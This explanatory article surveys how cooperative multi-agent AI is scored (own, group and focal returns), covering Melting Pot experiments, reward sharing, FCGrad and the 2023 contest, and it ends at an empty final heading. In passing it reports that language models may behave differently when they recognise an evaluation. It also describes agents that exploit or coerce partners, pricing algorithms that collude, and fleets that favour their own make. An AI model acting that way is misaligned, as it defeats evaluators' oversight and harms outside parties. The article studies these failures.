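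*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which describes test items for the tendencies of AI systems, treats this kind of neglect as a fault in its own right. Its items contrast cooperation that serves an agent's mandate with two opposite errors: refusing to coordinate or share work, and giving too much away, for example by absorbing a partner's failures, opening files beyond what policy allows, or conceding matters of substance to keep a partnership going. On such a test, more generosity doesn't always mean a better score. The right amount depends on what the agent's user or employer has authorized, which a sum of returns doesn't measure.

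Even designers who agree to count everyone may disagree about how. The choice between the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare looks like a matter for whoever reports the results, but it becomes a practical problem when designers build different choices into agents that later meet. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing unless they choose the same one:

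| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 on average | 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of returns is highest for Bach, the minimum return is highest for Stravinsky, and Nash welfare is highest for the coin toss. If one designer trains an agent to maximize the sum and another trains an agent to maximize the minimum, the first agent goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This is the worst outcome in the game, even though both objectives account for everyone's welfare. Self-play would not reveal the problem, because two copies of either agent always choose the same concert.

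Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms that produce cooperation in simpler games fail in games like this one. Agents that could switch between several norms cooperated significantly more, but they also found a basic trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit. An agent that will accept any reasonable norm gives its partner an incentive to insist on the one that suits the partner best. Collective return measures how well the pair did, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that yielded sensibly from one that a stubborn partner exploited.

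### Pursuing one's own goals through mutual gains

Dafoe and colleagues expect machine agents often to act on behalf of particular people, which is a reason to score an agent by its own return. They want the field to take agents' basic preferences as given and to ask how parties with different preferences can improve their joint welfare. In one of their examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several busy lanes. A second car will make room in its lane only if the first commits to moving on instead of staying there. If the first car can make that commitment credible, both can benefit without either caring about the other. This requires understanding what the other driver wants, communicating and making believable promises. A car with these skills gets through traffic faster, so its own return reflects them.

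Another argument concerns stability. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, points out that nobody can assume every agent in an open system has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will survive stronger optimization. The post proposes changing the rules of the interaction, rather than the agents' goals, until cooperation is in each agent's interest. This suggests testing the rules as much as the agents, by keeping the same self-interested agents, changing the rules, and measuring how often the agents reach outcomes that benefit everyone.

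Repeated play is the best-known change of this kind. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the players meet again and again, each round counts γ times as much as the one before (with γ below 1), and the co-player follows the "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 ÷ (1 − γ). Defecting at once earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + γ ÷ (1 − γ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

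3 ÷ (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ ÷ (1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3.

So an agent that maximizes only its own return should cooperate with this co-player unless it heavily discounts future rewards. But if the co-player always cooperates, the best policy is to defect in every round and collect 4 each time. With the same game and metric, a high individual return is evidence of cooperation in the first case and of exploitation in the second. This is the main objection to individual return, and it is why defenders of the metric add that the setting must be suitable.

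Individual return also rewards hard bargaining. In the concert game, player 1 earns 4 if it holds out for Bach and player 2 gives in, and 2 if it agrees to Stravinsky. Both players gain from either agreement, but if both hold out for the concert they prefer, they get nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn more generally that when a game has several good equilibria, each player may follow one that is slightly better for itself, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

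A contest can give entrants a further incentive to harm others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from July 2026, examines how to reward results in tournaments of mixed-motive games. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, an entrant can gain by lowering a rival's return even when its own stays the same. The game may allow mutual gains, but the entrants are still competing for a single first place.

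### The self-driving fleet

Focal per-capita return lies between these two positions, and the self-driving fleet that Leibo and colleagues use to motivate Melting Pot shows why. The fleet's unknown share of the traffic could even change from day to day, for instance if a competitor recalls its vehicles or a government bans human driving. Leibo and colleagues ask three things of the fleet:

1. Its cars must perform well across a range of situations in which road users depend on one another.
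2. They must deal effectively with strangers, who may well be human.
3. They must pass the test "what if everyone behaved like that?"

Focal return gives equal weight to every car in the manufacturer's fleet. A car that gives way to another in the fleet may not lower the fleet's return, so the metric allows for some sacrifice by individual cars. Delays to cars outside the fleet count only if they end up affecting the fleet. The score therefore reflects the manufacturer's interests, which are broader than one driver's but narrower than a traffic authority's.

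The effect of pushing into a queue depends heavily on the fleet's size. Suppose that a car which pushes in saves 10 seconds for itself and delays other cars by 25 seconds in total, spread evenly over the traffic. If the fleet makes up a fraction *s* of all cars and every fleet car pushes in, the average fleet car saves 10 − 25*s* seconds, and the average car on the road loses 15*s* seconds.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Average fleet car | Average car on the road |
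|---|---|---|
| 10% | saves 7.5 seconds | loses 1.5 seconds |
| 40% | no change | loses 6 seconds |
| 60% | loses 5 seconds | loses 9 seconds |
| 100% | loses 15 seconds | loses 15 seconds |

Pushing in always makes traffic worse, but it saves the fleet time until the fleet makes up 40% of traffic. A benchmark that tests the fleet once at 10% and once at 60% would favour pushing in, with an average saving of 1.25 seconds. Adding a test at 100%, as the third requirement effectively does, turns that saving into an average loss of about 4 seconds. This universalization test captures some of what collective return measures, without counting any outsider's return. How much it captures depends on how heavily the test is weighted against the others.

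Focal return can also miss harm to background players. Imagine a fleet of cars that recognise one another, give way to their own make and push in front of everyone else. The fleet does well when it makes up all the traffic, because every car gives way to the others. It also does well as a minority, because its cars gain by pushing in front of other drivers. The harm to those drivers would show up only in the background return. Teams in the 2023 contest did submit agents that told focal players from background players.

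Leibo and colleagues knew that the main score excludes outsiders. They wanted one rigorous, easily interpreted number for comparing algorithms, and they left fitness for practical use to secondary measures. They suggest that background agents can stand in for the people a deployed system would affect, so that a drop in background return is a warning of harmful side effects. This split is reasonable for a research tool, but it works less well once a prize or a reputation depends on the main score, because developers then have little reason to improve the secondary ones.

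### Two definitions of cooperative intelligence

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), who organised the contest in 2023, tried to combine the two views in one definition. They started from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They call an agent cooperatively intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many other agents. They defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns. They chose the sum for simplicity and took no position on whether Nash welfare or the lowest return would be better.

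Their formula is shorter than their definition:

cooperative intelligence = average focal per-capita return over the chosen scenarios

The metric used by Trivedi and colleagues is the focal agents' average return, which measures how well those agents achieve their own goals. It does not include the sum of everyone's returns. Social welfare affects the evaluation only through the choice of scenarios, which the researchers restricted to those where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare.

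That restriction is too weak to ensure that focal return measures both halves of the definition. The public goods game with one visitor and three contributors meets it, because a visitor who contributes does well and so does everyone else. Yet the formula gives a higher score, 25 against 20, to a visitor who keeps its points at the others' expense. Promoting welfare would have to be the best way to get a high return, or the only way.

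In *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the page announcing the competition, the Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants that agents must behave cooperatively to attain a high per-capita return. The contest's results did not support this claim, and Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several welfare metrics would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the single score did.

The next contest moved from game-playing networks to agents built on language models, in text-based scenarios that run on a platform called Concordia. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, repeated the earlier definition and again promised a ranking by average returns. The paper that followed, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), changed the wording and defines cooperative intelligence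 by an agent's success in achieving mutual gains with a wide range of co-players. It limits the test to "cooperation-eliciting" settings, where an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain.

The words "only if" supply the condition that was missing in 2023. If a visitor can profit by keeping its points while others contribute, the scenario doesn't belong in the test. It is unclear whether designers can build scenarios that meet such a strict condition, but the definition now specifies what they have to achieve.

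Mutual gain is also narrower than social welfare. The lone contributor among three free riders raises the total by 10 points but loses 5 itself, so it promotes social welfare without achieving a mutual gain. Under the 2025 definition, an agent that declines to contribute in that case has not missed a chance for mutual gain. The definition therefore avoids rewarding agents for letting others exploit them or the people they act for.

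Another advantage is that a designer can recognise a mutual gain without comparing one player's points with another's, since each party only has to do better by its own measure. Smith and colleagues go further and decide in advance which strategies in each scenario count as cooperative, partly to avoid the difficulties of comparing welfare between people. However, the mutual-gain definition doesn't specify how the parties should divide what they gain. In the concert game, the 4–1 split and the 2–2 split both leave each player better off than disagreement does, so a designer who thinks one of them is more cooperative needs a separate principle of fairness.

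### Skills that also serve coercion

Both definitions describe an ability, and the abilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. Dafoe and colleagues point out that knowing what another party wants makes it easier to propose a good deal but also to find a weak point, and that an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats.

The concert game shows how hard this is to detect from returns. Suppose player 1 can publicly commit to choosing Bach. Player 2 then gets 1 if it also chooses Bach and nothing otherwise, so it chooses Bach. Player 1's return is 4 and the total is 5, each the highest possible. By both individual and collective return, the outcome is a success, although player 2 gets half of what it would have had at Stravinsky. An evaluator would notice the problem only by comparing player 2's return with what it gets alongside other partners.

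Background return is an incomplete remedy, because pressure on others is sometimes legitimate. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. In Clean Up, an agent that punishes a free rider lowers that player's return but may eventually benefit everyone. A researcher who sees a low background return still has to find out whose returns fell and why.

Cooperation can harm people who are not players in the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between two pricing algorithms would be collusion. Collective return counts only those to whom the designer gave a reward, so if a benchmark models the two sellers as players and their customers as part of the environment, collusion raises collective return as well as individual and focal return.

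The Cooperative AI Foundation has responded by favouring what it calls differential progress, meaning research that advances capabilities which raise social welfare in many environments faster than capabilities that are equally useful for deception or manipulation. To measure this, researchers would need to score both cooperative and coercive skill, because a rise in the first means little if the second rises just as fast. Tests for coercive skill are less developed, and the foundation has funded a 2025–2026 project at Uppsala University to find practical ways of measuring it in AI systems.

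Some recent proposals move away from returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from November 2025, recommends breaking cooperative behaviour into capabilities and propensities and testing those. One reason is that language models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and they may easily recognise a simulated dilemma unlike anything they meet in normal use. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues similarly that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. If that is right, replacing one kind of return with another won't be enough.

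Separating capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do) addresses a weakness in all the returns. An agent with a high return in a friendly scenario has shown that it can cooperate there, but it might use the same skills to exploit someone when that would bring a higher return. Propensities are also hard to score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of a tendency to punish, which can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another. To decide which it does in a given game, a researcher still has to look at what happens to the players, and therefore choose whose returns to count.

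## What do agents learn when trained on each metric?

One can test what a metric encourages by training the same algorithm twice, once on each agent's own return and once on the group's per-capita return, and changing nothing else. Leibo and colleagues did this in 2021 with the first version of Melting Pot and found that training on the group's return often produced agents that coped less well with unfamiliar agents.

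### The 2021 experiment

At the time, the suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established actor-critic method; V-MPO, a newer method that was among the best on single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent games. For each substrate, they trained one agent per player slot for a billion steps each, with all the agents taking part in every episode. For the 17 substrates that were not zero-sum, they repeated the training but gave every agent the group's mean reward. They call these agents prosocial and the others selfish, where "selfish" means only that an agent's reward excludes everyone else's.

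Prosocial agents had lower focal return than selfish ones, averaged over the test scenarios. This may be because the prosocial agents learned to do well as a group but then failed with strangers, or because they never learned to do well as a group.

Self-play scores separate the two, because per-capita return in self-play is exactly what the prosocial agents trained to increase. Three algorithms and 17 substrates give 51 comparisons. In the raw scores, prosocial agents did better in 23 of them and worse in 22. The other six were ties at zero in the cooking games, which no agent learned. With only one training run per algorithm and substrate, small differences mean little, but some were very large. These are the self-play returns for V-MPO:

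| Substrate | Trained on own return | Trained on group return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Stag Hunt | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Territory: Open | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 185.6 | 73.7 |

In the first three games, selfish behaviour hurts the group badly, and sharing the reward helped with all three algorithms. In the last three, agents trained with shared reward achieved a lower group return than agents trained without it. The most extreme case was OPRE in Metabolic Cycles, which scored 5.1 with shared reward and 237.9 without.

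The two versions of Commons Harvest show that what agents learn depends on the map as well as the reward. Any player can reach the apples in Commons Harvest: Open, but in the Closed version the apples are in rooms whose entrance a single player can defend. An agent that controls a room benefits from its own restraint, so training on its own return can teach it to harvest sustainably.

The number of players matters for a similar reason. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained agents on their own returns in Commons Harvest while adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it. The player who picks an apple gets all of its value, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each player's share of the loss shrinks as the group grows.

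### Meeting strangers

Stag Hunt gives the clearest example of agents that did well in training and then failed with strangers. In Melting Pot's version, eight players walk around collecting tokens for "stag" or "hare". When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game pays both according to the tokens they hold. Two stag players do best, but a player who tries for stag alongside a hare player does badly. Here are the focal returns for OPRE:

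| Situation | Trained on own return | Trained on group return | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| One visitor among seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| One visitor among seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Two visitors among six reciprocators | 40.4 | 27.7 | 4.0 |

The reciprocators start with stag and switch permanently to hare once a partner plays hare. In Bach or Stravinsky, Melting Pot's version of the concert game, OPRE agents trained on either reward scored about the same in self-play (10.4 and 10.6). In one of the two scenarios with unfamiliar partners, the selfish agents scored 8.9 and the prosocial ones 1.6.

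Leibo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If everyone in training cooperates, an agent learns only how to cooperate. It gets no practice at noticing defectors or protecting itself from them, so they can exploit it. Agents trained on their own returns meet selfish partners throughout training and have to cope with them.

That fits the result with hare players, although "exploit" is a strong word when a hare player needn't gain from the other player's failed hunt. It doesn't fit the result with stag players. Those bots cooperate by playing stag, and the right response is to do the same, yet the prosocial visitor still earned less than half of its self-play return. Similarly, in Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 each in self-play but 5.7 when visiting seven bots that always cooperated.

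One possible explanation is that a prosocial agent's reward doesn't depend on who earns the points. When two other players interact, the group's mean rises just as much as if the agent had taken part on the same terms. This hardly matters in self-play, where all the players have the same incentive. But a visiting agent that lets seven readily interacting bots pair off with one another earns a low return, and the scenario counts only the visitor's return. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but the prosocial agents' failures clearly involve more than exploitation by defectors.

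Some scenarios also reward behavior that few people would call cooperative. Selfish A3C agents earned 30.9 when placed among seven unconditional cooperators, and Leibo and colleagues describe exploiting these bots as the rational objective for a visitor. Part of the prosocial agents' lower focal return therefore comes from avoiding harm to others, or from never having learned how to exploit them.

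Commons Harvest: Open shows how much the mix of strangers matters. The focal returns for V-MPO were as follows:

| Situation | Trained on own return | Trained on group return | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| With two greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| With six greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

The selfish agents earn about 16 in every row because they strip the orchard themselves, whoever else is there. The prosocial agents lose most of their advantage when two greedy bots are present and all of it when there are six. Either kind of agent could therefore rank first in a benchmark, depending on how many greedy bots the benchmark includes.

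More recent tests had similar results. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine such games to run much faster and mixed agents trained on shared reward with agents trained on individual reward. In the open orchard, one selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns, because it picked the last apple in each patch while the cooperators held back even more than usual. In the closed orchard, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much damage, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

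Clean Up was the exception in 2021. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random there, and they kept their advantage when playing with unfamiliar agents. When three free riders joined, prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4 each, while all three kinds of selfish agent earned 0.0. This is probably because somebody has to clean before anyone can eat, so a group that never cleans has no food to protect from free riders.

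### What happened to the background agents

Leibo and colleagues also measured background return, excluding resident scenarios and zero-sum games. For all three algorithms, background agents earned more on average alongside the prosocial version. This is unsurprising, because the prosocial agents had trained to raise other players' rewards, but it means that background agents usually earned more alongside the agents with the lower main score.

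The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games. Prosocial agents had trained poorly in both, and an agent that can't run a reaction or cook a soup is of little use to a partner, whatever reward it was trained on.

Prosocial agents also usually did not reduce equality among background agents. In Chicken, a game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they greatly raised the background agents' return but made it slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that background agents benefited from partnering with prosocial agents or exploiting them, but there were too few prosocial agents for all of them to do so.

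### Did the result hold up?

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison for Melting Pot 2.0, with three training runs per substrate instead of one. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, and were again the only ones that clearly beat random behaviour in Clean Up. This time they also had the best scores in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma games and in the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. The Partnership version has rooms that take two players to defend.

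This is a substantial change, because Stag Hunt had been one of the main examples of prosocial failure. The new study doesn't show what caused it, and several differences between the studies could have contributed. Agapiou and colleagues had added many scenarios, changed the hardware set-up, retuned the algorithms and given A3C and OPRE the PopArt module, which V-MPO already had and which keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size. Prosocial training did worse on average in both studies, but its effect in a particular game may depend on details of the training.

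### The older case for prosocial agents

The 2021 failure in Stag Hunt was surprising partly because earlier work had recommended prosocial training for this kind of game. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) showed why it should help.

Suppose two players who hunt the stag together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 4. If a player thinks its partner will hunt with probability *p*, its expected return from hunting is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is at least 1 only if *p* is 5/6 or more. If two learners both start with a lower *p*, they both forage, and seeing each other forage lowers *p* further.

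Now let the player value both returns equally, by averaging them. Hunting together is still worth 2 and foraging together 1. If only one player hunts, the average is (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, whichever player it is. Foraging has become risky as well, because it might leave the partner to hunt alone. Hunting is now the better choice when

2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) ≥ −1.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 5/12.

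The player needs only half as much confidence that its partner will hunt before it hunts too. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in two-player games of this type, making even one player prosocial enough leaves joint hunting as the only stable outcome that learning can reach. In their simulations of the simple game, one prosocial player worked almost as well as two. The prosocial player also earned more for itself, because its partner learned to hunt.

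The benefit was less dependable in larger games. With five players in a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial player had little influence. In a project whose success depended on the lowest effort any player made, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

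Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, that shared rewards are noisier and so can slow learning, and that selfish play is better if the partner doesn't adapt. Partners don't adapt in Melting Pot's test scenarios. Some background bots respond to what they see, but none of them learns, so a prosocial visitor can't gradually teach seven hare players to hunt stag. The two sets of results are compatible because the 2017 study measured how agents influence partners who are still learning, while Melting Pot measures how well agents fit in with partners whose policies are fixed.

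### Why shared reward is hard to learn from

The poor self-play scores in Chemistry and Territory need a different explanation, since no strangers were present. Leibo and colleagues point to two known problems with shared reward.

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward. Suppose an action raises an agent's own return by *d* and affects nobody else, and each of the N players' returns also varies randomly and independently, with standard deviation σ. An agent trained on its own return has to detect an effect of *d* against noise of σ. An agent trained on the group's mean return has to detect *d*/N against noise of σ/√N, so the effect is √N times smaller relative to the noise. Detecting it takes N times as many episodes, because the number needed grows with the square of that factor. Real returns aren't independent, so this is only a guide.

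Shared reward makes up for this noise when an action mainly helps others. If an agent's cleaning lets six co-players pick 10 more apples each, the mean return over seven players rises by about 8.6, but the cleaner's own return doesn't change. In Clean Up, the noisy signal is still much better than none. In Territory, agents earn much of their reward from land they have claimed themselves, so sharing mostly adds noise.

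The second problem is the "lazy agent". Suppose one agent discovers how to run a reaction while another wanders about. Both receive the same rising reward, so the learning algorithm reinforces the wandering as well. Once the first agent is skilled, the second, still a beginner, may get in the way and lower the reward whenever it tries to help. It then learns to stay idle, and its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

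In the cooking games, an idle agent can score well when its partners are competent. In one scenario of the 2021 suite's Collaborative Cooking: Passable, a random agent scored 247.8, close to the 268.0 of an agent trained on that scenario. Selfish V-MPO agents, which had never learned to cook, scored 161.5. Agapiou and colleagues later saw the same pattern and attributed it to the random agent staying out of the way while the trained ones interfered.

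Guo and colleagues measured how much full sharing reduces group returns by varying how much reward the agents exchange. The ratio in the table below is how much a co-player's point is worth to an agent relative to one of its own. At a ratio of 0, each agent trains on its own return, and at 1, it trains on the group's. With seven players, a ratio of 0.5 means that an agent keeps a quarter of each point it earns and receives an eighth of each point anyone else earns. The entries are the returns of the trained groups.

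| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents trained only on the group's return achieved little more than half the group return of half-sharing agents. The shortfall came from learning rather than from the objective, because a group that maximized its return would by definition do at least as well as any other. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit easier to assign. The half-sharing result varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 340, but the gap between the two results is more than twice that.

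Partial sharing can also be enough in principle. In the public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, a contributor loses 5 points and the others gain 15 between them. If an agent values each of their points at a fraction *w* of one of its own, it gains from contributing when 15*w* is greater than 5, so when *w* is greater than one third. Sharing more than that adds noise without changing the best action.

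Agents need to share more of their reward in games where free-riding is more tempting. In Coop Mining, where players can dig iron alone or richer gold together, a ratio of 0.25 gives nearly the full benefit. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when a player gives it away, so agents have to trust one another to give something back, and any self-interest left in the reward lowers the total return.

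Agents can also give too much weight to others' rewards. Guo and colleagues trained some agents toward an "altruistic" balance, in which others' rewards are as large as possible relative to their own. In the open orchard, these agents sometimes left apples for others and nobody picked them. Their return was about 255, compared with 420 for agents that valued everyone's rewards equally.

### When the objective is at fault

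Low returns from self-interested training can also have either cause. In the open orchard, the selfish agents in the 2021 experiment earned about half as much as agents that moved at random. The selfish agents had learned to pick apples so efficiently that none grew back, whereas the random agents accidentally left enough for more to grow.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tracked the group's total reward during training in a harvest game. The total for ordinary independent learners rose quickly to a peak and then fell to a much lower level, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. Agents whose reward included concern for others and for fairness improved slowly but continuously, and finished at about the independent learners' peak. A lack of skill can't explain the independent learners' decline, because they had already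 found a good way for the group to behave before further training on their own returns led them away from it.

Low scores in Clean Up are harder to interpret, because a player may have to clean for many steps in a row before the first apple appears. A selfish agent that never sees an apple gets no practice at picking them. This may explain why selfish A3C agents earned only 91.5 each alongside four altruists who did the cleaning, while an agent trained in that scenario earned 722.6. Self-interest should have been enough to score well there, since the selfish agents only had to eat.

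When their agents with memory did poorly in Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training to 14 million frames. The agents that couldn't observe others' rewards barely changed, apart from one version that collapsed into fighting with the zapping beam. One type of agent that could observe others' rewards kept improving.

### Training against fixed partners

A third option is to train an agent for its own return with partners that never change. Melting Pot's exploiters are trained this way on the test scenarios, for up to a billion steps.

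Exploiters generally did very well as visitors. When they joined seven unconditional cooperators in Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned 55.7, compared with 30.9 for the best agent that hadn't trained there. But in Clean Up with three free riders, exploiters earned 0.0 while prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4. In Commons Harvest: Open with two greedy bots, exploiters earned 16.1 and prosocial V-MPO agents earned 24.5.

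The bots in these resident scenarios are fixed, but several exploiters fill the other places, and each trains for its own return. The exploiters therefore face the same social dilemma among themselves that selfish agents face in self-play. Each does better if another cleans, so no one cleans. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that shared reward within their group would better indicate the highest achievable score, which amounts to training directly on focal per-capita return.

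Other exploiters failed because their partners were too difficult to learn against. In Commons Harvest: Closed, four exploiters among twelve bots that zap intruders earned 0.0, while selfish V-MPO agents trained in self-play earned 81.2. Agents in self-play start out equally unskilled and improve together, whereas an exploiter faces expert opponents from the start of training and may never get far enough into a room to discover the rewards inside.

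A more recent benchmark, *Molten Pot*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains agents offline, using only recordings of past games. Agents might have to learn this way where experimenting on real people is impractical. The benchmark uses five Melting Pot substrates, 47 scenarios and about a terabyte of recorded play, and it has three settings. In the first, an agent learns one scenario with fixed background agents. In the second, it learns from the pooled recordings of all the scenarios of a substrate, so one policy has to cope with many kinds of partner without information about which kind it is playing with. The third tests agents on social situations that were missing from the recordings.

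All four algorithms tested on the benchmark had clear limitations. The announcement for Cooperative AI's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), a seminar on the benchmark by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, describes a "social robustness gap" in which existing algorithms may reach high returns but often fail when partners change roles or become quicker or slower to reciprocate. An agent trained against fixed partners can evidently learn what works on them without learning much about cooperation.

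### Combining the two objectives

If each objective fails in its own way, an agent might do better by training on both. The simplest method is a weighted average, but the two objectives can conflict. Kim and Sycara (2025) propose FCGrad, a method for handling such conflicts, in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*.

Algorithms of this kind improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises an objective fastest. FCGrad computes one gradient for the agent's own expected return and another for the group's mean. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, it follows a weighted average of the two. If the angle is wider, it takes the gradient of whichever expected return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other.

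For example, in a network with two parameters, the gradient for the agent's own return might be (2, 0) and the gradient for the group's return (−1, 1). These conflict because their dot product, −2, is negative. If the agent is earning less than the group's average, FCGrad changes (2, 0) to (1, 1). A small step in that direction still raises the agent's own return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged. An agent earning more than average would instead follow an adjusted version of the group's gradient.

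Kim and Sycara compared methods in three games, with four training runs each. In their four-player version of Clean Up, training on the group's return led one agent to clean most of the time while another monopolised the apples. Training on individual returns failed to produce useful learning. FCGrad's mean return was about as high as that of the group objective, and its poorest agent did better than under any other method. The Gini coefficients, where 0 is perfect equality, were:

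| Training method | Unfair Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return with aversion to inequality | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted average of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

The simple weighted average shows that much of the gain in the first two games comes from just combining the objectives. In Harvest, inequality-averse agents achieved the most equal result but had low returns.

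The loss in total return from making returns equal is easiest to see in Unfair Coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. The green player owns 15 of every 16 coins, and the red player owns the other one. If each takes only its own, green gets 15 points and red gets 1 for every 16 coins. If red also takes *x* of green's coins, green gets 15 − 3*x* and red gets 1 + *x*, so both get 4.5 when *x* is 3.5. The total falls from 16 to 9, but the lower return rises from 1 to 4.5 and the product of the two returns rises from 15 to about 20.

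Kim and Sycara prove that the gap between an agent's return and the group's mean shrinks to zero under certain conditions, one of which is that the gradients keep conflicting. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. They also chose a different weighting for each game, and the agents needed access to one another's rewards during training. They scored agents only alongside the partners they had trained with, so the results don't show how an FCGrad agent would fare with an unfamiliar free rider.

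## What happened when contestants competed on focal return?

The Melting Pot Contest of 2023 offered $10,000 in prizes for the agents with the highest focal per-capita return. This gave contestants an incentive to raise that metric, much as a training algorithm raises whatever quantity the researcher chooses, so the contest shows what people build when focal return is the goal.

### How the contest worked

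According to Trivedi and colleagues, the contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Each team had to submit agents for four games:

| Game | Players | What players do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | pick apples and clean the river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then meet in pairs |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | claim walls for reward, break into other rooms, and knock players out for good |
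| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | plant and eat berries of different colours |

The contest had three phases. During development, teams could see the code for 22 public scenarios and submit agents twice a day. In a ten-day practice phase, they also received scores on 12 hidden scenarios, three from each game, and could adjust their agents in response. For the final evaluation, each team picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted.

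| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes of each | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden, including the 12 from practice | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The organisers ranked teams by normalised focal return, on a scale where the best earlier baseline scores 1. Tešić and colleagues later reported that eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes of each final scenario.

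The ranking does not seem to have been due to luck. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped. The organisers also recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results so that a few extreme episodes can't decide the outcome. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* reports that the order of the teams held but the gaps between them became much smaller, so the leaders' margins came partly from their most extreme episodes. This check tests whether the contest measured focal return reliably, not whether focal return was the right metric.

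### The winning entry

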